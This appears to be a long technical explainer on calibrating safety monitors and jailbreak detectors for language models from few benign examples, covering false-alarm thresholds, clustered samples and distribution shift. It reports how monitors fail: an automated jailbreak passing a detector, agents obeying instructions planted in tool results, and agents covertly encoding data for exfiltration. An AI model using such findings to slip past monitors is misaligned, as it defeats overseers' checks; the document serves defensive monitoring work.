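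A detector needs 59 examples for one pattern, 194 for a thousand and 328 for a million. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of H, the number of patterns, so a detector can consider many patterns without an impractically large sample.

The guarantee covers each pattern separately. A thousand patterns that each occur in 1% of normal conversations could still produce alarms on most of the firm's traffic, so the firm would need held-out calibration here too. Siddiqui and colleagues write in the slides for their paper, "Every object is unusual in some ways!" They also note that detectors often perform very well with surprisingly few examples, which is less surprising if a detector uses few or simple patterns and they happen to be the ones that distinguish harmful items.

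### Features learned from other data

A detector can also use features already learned from a much larger collection. Perera and Patel (2018), in *Learning Deep Features for One-Class Classification*, report that methods trained only on the normal class had reached AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They illustrate the difficulty with the task of spotting abnormal chairs in photographs.

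Good features should place normal chairs close together and different kinds of object far apart. Training on normal chairs alone rewards only closeness, which a network can achieve perfectly by setting all its weights to zero, giving every image the same features. When Perera and Patel adjusted a pretrained network using only normal chairs, the normal and abnormal chairs ended up at the same point. They solved this by training on an unrelated set of labeled images at the same time, so that the network also had to keep different objects apart.

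Hayashi and colleagues make a similar point about autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild their input. These networks learn features suited to rebuilding an image, and those features may not help tell one kind of object from another. Pretrained classifiers supply better features because they have already learned from many categories. The firm's 40 conversations then only have to show where its own traffic falls among distinctions the network can already make.

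### 206,000 safe examples and six language models

Chen and colleagues' comparison of one-class detectors with a supervised probe is the most detailed study of this kind for language models. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model represents each concept as a direction in its internal space and each input as a combination of a few concepts.

To recover the concepts, Chen and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each model. This is a network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Their lists had 16,384 entries, and in some models only about 100 were nonzero for a typical input. They proposed that similar inputs have nonzero values in the same entries, a property they call local sparsity. A group of similar inputs would therefore vary in only a few directions, and a detector could learn those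 directions from far fewer examples.

The measurements support this. Across five models, the median group needed between 17.5 and 40.5 directions to account for 90% of its variation. For Llama 3 the figure was 22. If the rule of 11 examples per dimension applied to those directions alone, a group would need about 270 examples instead of 45,000. (This is optimistic, because the other 10% of the variation doesn't disappear.)

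Their simplest detector works as follows.

1. Record the model's internal numbers at the end of its response, and rewrite them with the sparse autoencoder.
2. Sort the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters.
3. Keep only the 25 to 400 entries that are most often active across all safe examples.
4. Score a new input by adding up its differences from the average of the nearest cluster on those entries.

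A more elaborate version learns which entries to keep in each cluster and scores an input by the error in its reconstruction of the original numbers. The safe examples came from mathematics, programming, general instructions and the harmless parts of safety benchmarks. Fitting the detectors used about 165,000 of them, and testing used the other 41,000 plus about 314,000 unsafe examples for each model. The unsafe examples covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks.

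The table gives each detector's AUROC. The last two columns show the share of unsafe items that the probe and the best one-class method for each model detected at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Language model | Supervised probe | Frequent entries | Learned entries | Gaussian mixture | Mahalanobis | Probe, detected at 5% | Best one-class, detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.881 | 0.892 | 96% | 69% |
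| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 91% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.942 | 0.914 | 96% | 64% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.843 | 95% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.861 | 0.901 | 94% | 64% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.756 | 88% | 36% |

One-class detection clearly works on the five larger models, though it misses far more than the probe does. Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map safe inputs close to a single point, had AUROCs between 0.389 and 0.665. Perera and Patel's work on chairs suggests one possible reason.

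The evidence that local sparsity is responsible is weaker. Averaged over the five larger models, the two new methods scored 0.904 and 0.909, while the Mahalanobis distance on the raw numbers scored 0.893. Discarding the less active entries helped substantially on GPT-oss and Gemma, but changed the AUROC by at most 0.014 on the other four models. When Chen and colleagues chose the most active entries separately for each cluster, a more local approach, the average fell to 0.790.

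The experiments also can't show how well any of these methods work with small samples, because the number of safe examples never changed. With 165,000 examples and 4,096 features, a full covariance matrix is no longer a problem, since the average distance is only about 2.5% higher for new normal points than for training points.

### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about their simplest detector. It compares the detector learned from n safe examples with an ideal version fitted to unlimited data. Under their assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two disagree on at most the following share of safe inputs:

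η + L × [ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) × (v + B√(2 log(4K/δ)))].

Here s is the largest number of retained entries that vary within any cluster, π is the share of safe inputs in the smallest cluster, and K is the number of clusters. The quantities v and B limit how widely inputs scatter around their cluster's average, and L limits how many inputs have scores close to the threshold.

The total number of entries, 16,384, doesn't appear in this expression. It matters only in a condition for identifying the most active entries, where it appears as a logarithm. For K clusters of equal size, reducing the sampling error to e takes a number of examples proportional to Ks/e². The important dimension is therefore s, the number of entries that vary within a cluster, as expected from local sparsity.

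Two terms, η and ρ, have no bound. η is the share of new safe inputs that the learned detector assigns to a different cluster than the ideal one would, and ρ is the error in the cluster averages that comes from learning the clusters from the same data. Both could depend heavily on dimension, because the detector forms its clusters using all 16,384 entries. The theorem also takes the sparse autoencoder as given. It covers only safe inputs, and local sparsity can't be used to determine whether unsafe inputs lie far from the clusters.

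The condition for identifying the most active entries is demanding too. If γ is the gap in frequency between the last entry kept and the first one dropped, the theorem requires

n ≥ 8 log(4 × 16,384/δ)/γ².

With δ = 5%, the theorem requires about 113/γ² examples. Since γ can't exceed 1, it doesn't apply to samples smaller than about 113. Even with 165,000 examples, it applies only if the last entry kept is active at least 2.6 percentage points more often than the next one.

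A deployer would also have to choose the detector's settings. Chen and colleagues chose theirs by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, so a firm with only benign conversations couldn't tell good settings from bad ones. The choice made a large difference. On Ministral, the simplest detector had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3 with 100 clusters, its AUROC was 0.915 when it kept 200 entries and 0.383 when it kept 25.

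The detectors also offer little protection against a determined attacker. In a separate test, an automated jailbreak method succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2. The simplest detector flagged none of them, even though the attack wasn't designed to lower the anomaly score.

### Two unfamiliar kinds of benign text

Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the reference data: HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks a sensible continuation of a passage, and a collection of ordinary requests for help. As described earlier, the simplest detector had false-positive rates of up to 92% on these inputs. With them among the benign examples, its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, and it did worse than chance on three of the six models.

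Chen and colleagues fixed this with a small share of labeled data. They used 1% of the unsafe examples, 1% of the unfamiliar benign ones and half of the familiar safe ones to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. The AUROC of the two new methods rose to between 0.962 and 0.990, and the false-positive rate on the unfamiliar text fell to 4.1% or less.

The repair works because unsafe inputs and unfamiliar benign inputs concentrate in different clusters. Depending on the model, two to nine clusters contained half of the unsafe examples and one to three contained half of the unfamiliar benign ones, with no overlap between the two sets of clusters. Rescaling can therefore lower the scores in some clusters and raise them in others.

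For the firm, 1% is a lot of data, about 3,100 labeled unsafe examples and 540 benign ones. Smaller amounts also helped. With roughly ten labeled examples, the simplest detector's AUROC was already between 0.730 and 0.892. But the labeled examples came from the same two benign collections as the test items, so the experiment doesn't show how the repaired detector would handle a third collection.

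### What five examples can do

Some detectors need very few normal examples of their own. *Normality Constraint Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models pretrained on large collections of time series, such as sensor readings and server loads. These models learn to reconstruct or forecast a series, and a detector can treat large errors as anomalies. But a model trained on enough patterns may predict the anomalies well too.

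Zhou and colleagues leave the pretrained model unchanged and train a small add-on on five normal samples. The add-on finds the main directions in which the features of those samples vary, then pulls the features of new data toward normal values along those directions. This makes the model worse at predicting anomalies, so they are easier to detect. The add-on has about 14,200 parameters and trains in around two seconds.

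Zhou and colleagues tested the addition with eight pretrained models on ten data sets. Their measure summarizes precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the true-positive rate over many thresholds, and the best possible score is 1. The models' average scores were between 0.18 and 0.28 without the addition and between 0.28 and 0.34 with it. For the model they list first, about half of the gain came from one data set, recorded at a water-treatment plant. Each of the five samples is a long stretch of measurements that the method cuts into many pieces, so five samples contain more information than one might expect.

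Image detectors can work the same way, using a pretrained network to supply the features and a few normal pictures to estimate what normal looks like. To see why so few can be enough, suppose a pretrained model describes each conversation with 20 independent features whose spread is already known, and harmful conversations center on a point six standard deviations from the normal average. The detector only has to estimate that average, and it scores each conversation by its distance from the estimate. If the features follow bell curves, one normal example gives an AUROC of about 0.95, five give about 0.99, and unlimited examples would add only about another 0.01.

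A good AUROC takes fewer examples than a strict threshold, which needs hundreds. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a rough estimate of the average is enough to rank most harmful conversations above most benign ones. A threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the score that only one benign conversation in a hundred exceeds, and a sample of five has only about a 5% chance of including one that scores that high.

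Suppose the firm fits the detector to five conversations and sets the threshold at the highest score among five others. Across such samples, the false-positive rate averages 1 in 6, and it falls between 1% and 45% in nine out of ten of them. Better features would lower the scores of benign conversations relative to harmful ones, but they wouldn't narrow this range.

The firm also couldn't confirm an AUROC of 0.99, because it has no harmful conversations to test on. It has to trust that features that worked elsewhere will also separate harmful from ordinary conversations in its own traffic. If it accepts that, it can use five of its 40 conversations to estimate the average and the other 35 to set the threshold. If it sets the threshold at the highest of those 35 scores, the false-positive rate averages 2.8%, and the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 8.2%.

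## When examples repeat each other or miss rare kinds of normal behavior

The calculations so far treat the firm's 40 conversations as independent draws. Suppose instead that they came from eight customers, with five conversations each. A shop owner who pastes long order lists into the chat will probably do it every time, so the firm learns less from the fifth conversation with that customer than from the first. The formulas should then use a number smaller than 40.

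### Forty conversations from eight customers

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For groups of m examples each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same group. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With five conversations per customer and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 conversations count as about 13. The lowest false-positive rate the firm can promise at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), then rises from 7.2% to about 21%, or from 144 false alarms a day to more than 400.

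The 21% is approximate, because statisticians derived the design effect for averages and a threshold depends on the tail. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that the same formula works for thresholds when there are many groups, provided ρ measures whether two examples from the same group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. This can be very different from the correlation between their scores. In one of Noonan's examples, scores between 0 and 1 come in pairs. The two scores are identical in half the pairs and mirror images, such as 0.95 and 0.05, in the other half. The correlation between scores is zero, but at the 90th percentile the pairing increases the variance of the realized rate by 44%.

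The relevant correlation also changes with the threshold. Noonan scored 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, then repeatedly drew samples of about 1,000 sentences by selecting whole documents. Each sample was equivalent to about 217 independent sentences for a threshold at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile.

The firm has too few customers to rely on a large-sample formula, but it can calculate the worst case directly. The chance that all 40 scores fall below a given level is at most the chance that one conversation from each of the eight customers does. That chance is (1 − α)^8, where α is the share of benign traffic above the level. Setting it to 5% gives an α of 31%, so the firm can promise with 95% confidence that at most 31% of benign traffic scores above the highest of the 40. This holds however similar each customer's conversations are. If the scores follow bell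 curves with a correlation of 0.5 within each customer, the figure is about 11%. The firm can't tell where it lies between these figures, because only two of its conversations score above a 5% threshold, too few to show how alarms cluster.

The guarantee on the average false-alarm rate fails too. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work out the extreme case in which every example in a group has the same score. The realized rate then follows the Beta law for the number of groups. In this case, the firm's five highest scores would all belong to one customer, so the second-highest score, which the firm uses as its threshold, would equal the highest. Conversations from new customers would raise false alarms at an average rate of 1 in 9, or 222 a day, when the firm had planned for 98.

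Uneven groups reduce the effective sample size further. Noonan's formula for them replaces m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of examples. If one customer supplied 19 of the 40 conversations and seven others supplied three each, m becomes 10.6. With ρ still at 0.5, the effective sample size falls from 13 to 7.

Reviewing more conversations from the same customers adds little. Ten conversations from each of the original eight customers make 80, with an effective size of 14.5. Five from each of 16 customers also make 80, but with an effective size of 27. One from each of 40 customers gives an effective size of 40. Even in large collections, the effective size can be far below the actual count. Noonan examined 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions and, after breaking ties between scores, estimated that they were equivalent to about 1,300 independent examples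 for setting a threshold near the 90th percentile.

A threshold can pass a test on randomly split conversations and still do badly with new customers, because a random split puts conversations from the same customer in both the calibration and test sets. Noonan describes a system for finding names in text where 5.0% of examples fell beyond a 5% threshold under random splits, as intended, but 9.4% did on the original test data. Clustering may not explain the difference, since the test data could also have differed in other ways, but random splits would have missed the problem in either case.

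*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) restores the average guarantee for repeated measurements with hierarchical conformal prediction, which treats the group as the unit. The method needs enough groups because, according to *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), it raises the required coverage above the nominal level by (1 − α)/K, where K is the number of calibration groups. With a 5% target and eight customers, it would have to keep 106.9% of benign conversations below the threshold, which is impossible. It needs at least 19 customers, just as an average guarantee needs at least 19 independent examples.

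The firm may instead want a threshold for one large existing customer. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) considers using only that customer's data, which removes the problem of differences between customers. The firm would then need about 20 conversations from that customer for a 5% target.

### One alarm for a whole run

Examples also repeat each other within a single conversation. If the alarm unit is a whole conversation or run, false alarms have to be counted per conversation or run, not per message or step. An agent that edits code may take 50 steps to finish a task. If a monitor scores each step and stops the run at the first alarm, every run gives it 50 chances to be wrong. With a threshold that flags 1% of benign steps, and steps that are independent, the share of benign runs it flags is

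1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that the false alarm rate per step doesn't determine the rate per run. With the same rate per step, a monitor flags 1% of runs if false alarms always hit every step of a run together, but 50% if no run contains more than one false alarm.

If the firm calibrates on whole runs, it doesn't need to know how steps depend on one another. It scores each benign run by its highest-scoring step and chooses the threshold from these run scores. With 59 independent benign runs and the threshold set at the highest run score, it can be 95% confident of flagging at most 5% of benign runs. Those 59 runs contain 2,950 steps but count as 59 examples in the formula. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their monitor on whole sequences in the same way.

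The runs also need to be similar in length, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. A threshold that flags 5% of 50-step runs would flag about 19% of 200-step runs if the steps were independent.

Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, apply this to a network attack in which up to 10,000 identities each send a few harmless-looking requests and together map out a service. They sent about 3 million requests to fit and calibrate their detectors. Each alarm decision covered a complete stream of traffic, so these requests counted as 72 examples for fitting and 299 for calibration. For each detector, they took the maximum score in each calibration stream and set the threshold at the third highest of these 299 maximums.

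Setting the threshold at the third-highest of the 299 stream maximums gives an average false alarm rate of exactly 1%, since three of the 300 gaps lie above it. But it leaves a 42% chance that the real rate is above 1%. A threshold at the highest maximum would have met the 1% limit at 95% confidence. In tests on 160 benign streams, the detectors the paper highlights raised zero, one or two false alarms each, which is consistent with a rate of 1% but also with 0.5%. Tavakkoli and colleagues note that the guarantee assumes comparable monitoring periods, and that a production system would need its own rule for where one stream ends and the next begins.

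### Four tests of activation monitors

In an October 2026 paper, Gao asks when an activation probe can be trusted to raise alarms and distinguishes three problems. There may be too few independent benign units to set a threshold, which Gao calls a failure of tail identifiability. The threshold may be sound but higher than most harmful scores, which is a failure of separability. Or deployment traffic may differ from the calibration data, so the threshold doesn't transport. More calibration data can solve the first problem but may not help with the other two.

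Gao checks the first by applying the umbrella algorithm's rule to whole units, so the minimums at 95% confidence are again 59 units for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. With fewer units, the monitor abstains and raises no alarms. Gao doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

Four experiments applied this. The first monitor looked for high-stakes situations in users' messages. The second predicted whether a Llama model would refuse a request before the model had written anything. The third predicted whether an agent in the AgentDojo test suite would carry out instructions planted in tool results. The fourth predicted whether a web agent would fail its task. The table gives results for monitors that combined the activation probe with features of the visible text.

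| Test | Independent benign units for calibration | AUROC | Caught at 5% target | Caught at 10% target | Benign units flagged at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| Web agent | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The web-agent test failed on identifiability. It counted task templates rather than recorded steps, and many steps can come from one template. The first two monitors had enough calibration units and stayed within their false-alarm limits, but they missed the 80% detection rate Gao had set in advance, mostly because harmful and benign scores overlapped. They still caught more than monitors that used only the text features, so the probes were useful.

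AgentDojo failed on separability at the 5% target and on transport at the 10% target. The activation probe alone flagged 14 of 75 benign units there. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test units came from the same distribution, the probe would flag 14 or more only 0.17% of the time.

The AgentDojo result also depends on the alarm unit. Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit, to represent a system that retries its tasks. A safe attempt that set off an alarm counted as a false alarm for the whole case. Gao also recalibrated the text-only monitor for different numbers of attempts, and its detection rate at the 5% target was 36% with one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. More attempts give each benign case more chances of a high score, which raises the threshold. The set of cases with an unsafe attempt also grew from 14 to 38, so this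 isn't a clean comparison. A developer that calibrates on single attempts and then deploys an agent that retries has therefore measured the wrong false-alarm rate.

### Kinds of request the sample missed

If the firm draws its 40 conversations at random from 40 different customers, the effective sample size really is 40, but the sample can still miss entire kinds of ordinary request. A kind that makes up 1% of traffic has a 0.99^40 chance of being absent, or about 67%. If ten different kinds each make up 1% of traffic, the sample will miss nearly seven of them on average.

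Repeated examples from the same customers make a sample more likely to miss rare kinds of normal behavior. Suppose 5% of customers write in a mixture of two languages. A sample of 40 customers would include none of them 13% of the time, but a sample of eight customers would include none 66% of the time, even with five conversations from each.

The threshold guarantee still holds when the examples miss some kinds of normal behavior, because it covers the total false-alarm rate over all benign traffic and already allows for the chance of an unrepresentative draw. If the monitor flags every conversation of a kind that makes up 1% of traffic, this adds 20 false alarms a day. The firm could still be within its limit of 100, but customers who have that kind of conversation would set off an alarm every time. In Gao's AgentDojo test, at the 5% target, the text-only monitor flagged 2 of 75 benign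 cases, both among the 14 that involved the messaging service Slack. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the rate for one kind of task can differ from the overall rate of 2.7%.

Missing kinds do more damage when the sample also supplies the scoring rule, as Chen and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar benign text showed.

### Estimating what the sample has not shown

The firm can estimate how much of its traffic belongs to kinds it hasn't seen. Suppose staff sort the 40 conversations by type and find 13 about tracking parcels, eight about refunds, five about changes of address and four about passwords. Two more types occur twice each, and six types occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is the number of types that occur exactly once, N₁, divided by the number of conversations:

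N₁/n = 6/40 = 15%.

On this estimate, about 300 of the firm's 2,000 daily conversations are of a type that none of the 40 represents. If a detector flagged every unfamiliar conversation, these alone would cause about three times the 100 false alarms the firm planned for.

Alan Turing devised the formula while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025, *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*). Turing had a simple justification for it, which Good later forgot.

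*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) gives one explanation of why the estimate works. If you remove one conversation and its type doesn't appear among the other 39, that conversation would have surprised someone who had seen only those 39. Repeating this for each conversation produces six surprises, one for each type that occurs only once. The average, 6 in 40, estimates how often a new conversation would surprise someone who has seen 39 examples, which is nearly the same as the rate for someone who has seen 40.

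The estimate is imprecise for a sample this small. Chang and colleagues compare several confidence intervals, and the one their simulations favor for a case like this is

N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n,

where N₂ is the number of types that occur exactly twice. Here the square root is √10, so the interval is 15% plus or minus 15.5 percentage points. The unseen share could be anywhere from nothing to about 30%, or 600 conversations a day.

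The estimate also depends on how finely the staff sort conversations into types. It is zero if they put everything about deliveries, refunds and accounts under "customer service", because no type then occurs only once, and 100% if they treat every conversation as its own type. A type is useful if the monitor is likely to score its members in the same way.

Repeated examples can make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. Pananjady and colleagues analyze a sequence in which each item usually repeats the one before it. Almost no type then occurs exactly once, so the estimate can be close to zero even when at least three-quarters of the probability belongs to unseen types. More data doesn't correct the error. Suppose each of the firm's eight customers asks about one thing five times. Every type then occurs at least five times, so the formula estimates the unseen share as zero.

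Their remedy is to leave out an item's neighbors along with the item before checking for a match. The firm would leave out all of a customer's conversations at once. If three of the eight customers each raise a subject that no one else does, all 15 of their conversations count as surprises and the estimate is 15/40, or 37.5%. With only eight customers the estimate is still rough, but it is more plausible than zero.

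Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn the same idea into a rule for when to stop testing. A developer runs an AI system on one task after another and records each new type of failure. After every run, their algorithm gives an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal another new type. This limit holds at every step simultaneously, so the developer can check it after each run and stop as soon as it looks low enough. An ordinary confidence limit becomes unreliable when used this way.

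They tested the algorithm on real coding-agent sessions, which a language model had sorted into 538 types of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a new type was below 10%. A narrower agent would need fewer sessions. The firm is interested in types of ordinary request, and there may be fewer of those, though the arithmetic is the same. Even so, the result suggests that the firm can learn little from 40 conversations about what is missing.

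### Choosing varied examples by hand

One sensible way to choose the 40 reference conversations is to look for as many different kinds as possible. If they include a bereavement, a customs dispute and a customer who writes in two languages, the detector is less likely to treat similar conversations as attacks. A fortieth conversation about tracking a parcel would add little.

The same choice can bias a calibration set. Suppose that unusual conversations make up 10% of benign traffic and all score higher than the rest, and that staff fill half of the 40 places with them. If the firm puts its threshold at the second-highest score as before, the real false-positive rate averages about 1%, well below the 5% it was aiming for. The firm gets fewer false alarms, but it will miss attacks that a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would have caught. If staff choose tidy, typical conversations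 instead, the threshold will be too low.

Testers can correct for oversampling some kinds of task if they know how much more often each kind appears in testing than in use. Li and colleagues weight each observation by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in testing. In the firm's case, each unusual conversation gets a weight of 10%/50% = 0.2 and each ordinary one a weight of 90%/50% = 1.8. Ten unusual conversations then have a combined weight of 2, which is 5% of 40, so the threshold should be the tenth-highest score. The real rate averages 4.8%.

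Weighting can make the threshold more precise. In this example the standard deviation of the real rate is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for 40 conversations drawn at random, because more of the sample comes from the part of the traffic that determines the threshold. But the firm has to know that unusual kinds make up 10% of traffic, and it has to draw at random within each group. The gain also depends on the unusual kinds scoring highest. A single ordinary conversation with a very high score would count as much as nine unusual ones and could move the threshold a lot.

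When people pick examples by eye, nobody knows the selection probabilities or can infer them from the scores. Noonan gives an example of two populations that produce identical samples. In the first, reviewers keep conversations regardless of score. In the second, high scores are more common, but reviewers discard just enough high-scoring conversations to make the sample match the first. A threshold that flags 10% of the first population flags 18.1% of the second. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two samples would still look the same.

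The firm can get the benefits of both methods by choosing reference data for variety and calibration data at random. The threshold guarantee holds for any scoring rule fixed in advance, however staff chose the examples behind it. But staff need to set aside the random calibration set first, then look for unusual examples elsewhere, preferably among customers who don't appear in it. If they instead take the 12 strangest of 40 random conversations as reference data and calibrate on the other 28, they remove the high scores that the threshold depends on, and the monitor will flag too much.

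## When the examples differ from the traffic the monitor will see

All the guarantees so far assume that the calibration examples and the future benign items are exchangeable. Under that assumption, a threshold from 40 conversations goes wrong only if those 40 happen to be unusual. If the 40 come from a different kind of traffic, there is a second source of error. Write p_old for the share of benign items above the threshold in the traffic that supplied the examples, and p_new for the share in the traffic the monitor actually sees. Then

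realized rate − target = (p_old − target) + (p_new − p_old).

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The second is the shift between the old traffic and the traffic the monitor will see, and collecting more of the old traffic doesn't reduce it.

A modest shift in scores can change the false-positive rate a lot. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the new benign traffic scores half a standard deviation higher on average. A threshold set for 5% then flags 12.6% of it, and one set for 1% flags 3.4%. If the shift is a full standard deviation, the rates are 26% and 9.2%. In both cases, the stricter threshold exceeds its target by a larger factor.

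### Examples from another source

A firm with few conversations of its own might borrow benign examples from a public collection. The test by Tehabsim and colleagues described earlier covered five jailbreak detectors on each of four language models. Four of the detectors use the model's internals, and the fifth uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The 200 curated prompts came from the Dolly collection, and the messages from real chatbot users came from the ToxicChat and WildChat collections.

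The 11.6% to 27.2% range given earlier is for a detector called MTK on ToxicChat. If MTK's scores followed a bell curve, those rates would correspond to shifts of about 0.45 and 1.04 standard deviations. On new Dolly prompts with Llama 2, its rate stayed close to 5%, so the threshold was right for the data source used to set it.

With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the excess over the 5% target could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, the one-sided 95% limit on the measured rate would be about 9%. Most of the margin above 5% comes from the variation that the Beta law gives for 200 examples, and the rest comes from measuring the rate on only 500 prompts. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model were above the limit, and the highest rate was 30.4%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 exceeded the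 5% target. The other flagged only 1.6%, which shows that a threshold set on different data can also be too high.

The researchers also calibrated on about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat itself. MTK's realized false-positive rates on other ToxicChat prompts were then between 3.2% and 5.4%. Because this calibration set was also five times as large as the Dolly one, they repeated the test with ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly sample to isolate the effect of the source. The false-positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source was responsible for the gap.

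Part of the explanation is that MTK's reference data include 300 Dolly prompts. The calibration set used other Dolly prompts, but these resembled the reference data enough to get low scores, which lowered the threshold. A firm that fits a detector to tidy examples and calibrates it on more tidy examples would have the same problem. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity detector has no reference data and still flagged between 12.2% and 17.4% of ToxicChat. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly.

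A threshold set on one collection of real chatbot messages can flag a much larger share of another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set 1% thresholds for seven monitors using 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. By the Beta law, a sample that large should give a real rate between about 0.8% and 1.2% on more WildChat messages. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large record of chatbot use. Karne had filtered both collections in the same way. One visible difference between them is that 46% of the WildChat messages were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS messages.

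At the firm's volume, a 1% target means 20 false alarms a day, and these thresholds would have produced 40 to 72. The opposite error is harder to notice. Thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, or 4 to 10 conversations a day. A firm might welcome the drop in false alarms without realizing that the monitor was also missing more harmful requests. In Karne's main test, one guard missed 245 of 344 harmful requests with the WildChat threshold and 330 with the LMSYS threshold.

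A threshold calibrated on a mixture of sources gives the intended false-positive rate only for that mixture. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold of their cyber-misuse probe to flag 5% of benign traces in a validation set that combined several sources. On similar test data, the probe flagged 5.4% of benign traces overall, but the rate varied widely by source.

| Source of benign traces | Share flagged |
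|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions (not in the mixture) | 0.56% |
| Synthetic traces from automated testing | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Cybersecurity conversations from the vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Agent traces from the security firm Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. Even if we ignore it, a company whose users only write ordinary code would get about a ninth of the nominal rate, while one that serves security researchers might get twice the nominal rate. A 5% rate advertised by a vendor applies to that vendor's own mix of customers.

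The most extreme case comes from legitimate work that looks like the behavior the monitor is meant to catch. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for signs that an agent is secretly encoding data to smuggle it out. They set the threshold so that only 1.5% of 500 ordinary responses exceeded it. On legitimate tasks that involved encoding, the monitor's false-positive rate was 0% with one host model, 18.8% with a second and 100% with a third. Ordinary responses contain little encoding, so even 50,000 of them might not have revealed this problem. The local-sparsity detector failed in a similar way on two unfamiliar kinds of benign text.

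### A different set of reference examples

The examples that shape the scoring rule can be a poor match too. MTK is the detector from the earlier experiment with a bank of benign and malicious references. At each layer of the language model, it finds the k benign references nearest to the prompt and counts how many malicious references are nearer than each of them. If m_j is the count for the j-th nearest benign reference, the feature for that layer is

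r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ m_j.

MTK then checks whether the pattern of r across layers is unusual. Because r depends only on the order of a prompt's neighbors, replacing a few reference examples near the prompt can change the prompt's score.

Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the bank at random and held everything else fixed, including the test prompts. On Mistral, the share of suffix jailbreaks that MTK detected ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw. When they varied all the random components of the released software together, the range was the same, but the overall AUROC changed relatively little. They caution that the bank isn't always the main source of variation, because the variation between banks wasn't consistently larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

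A few oddly formatted examples in a bank can also affect the measured AUROC. The Llama 2 bank contained three malicious entries with odd formatting, which often ranked close to the suffix jailbreaks. Across 50 draws, the AUROC for those jailbreaks rose with the number of such entries in the bank, and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered it. A developer could mistake the higher AUROC for evidence that the monitor recognizes attacks.

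A deployer who assembles a new bank should also expect somewhat worse results than the published ones, because a new random draw is unlikely to do as well as the one used in MTK's released settings. The released random seed ranked first of 50 runs by average AUROC over the attack families for three language models, and second for the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about how the developers chose those seeds.

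### The same source at a later time

Suppose the firm draws its 40 conversations at random from its October traffic. By January, a fifth of its conversations are about returning gifts, which hardly anyone mentioned in October. If the monitor flags half of those and 5% of the rest, the overall false alarm rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, or 280 a day.

*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies computer security detectors that learn from normal data only. It calls a change in the distribution of normal data a normality shift, and lists new software patches, devices and network protocols as common causes. New kinds of attack don't make such a detector outdated, because it never learned the old kinds, but a normality shift affects it more severely.

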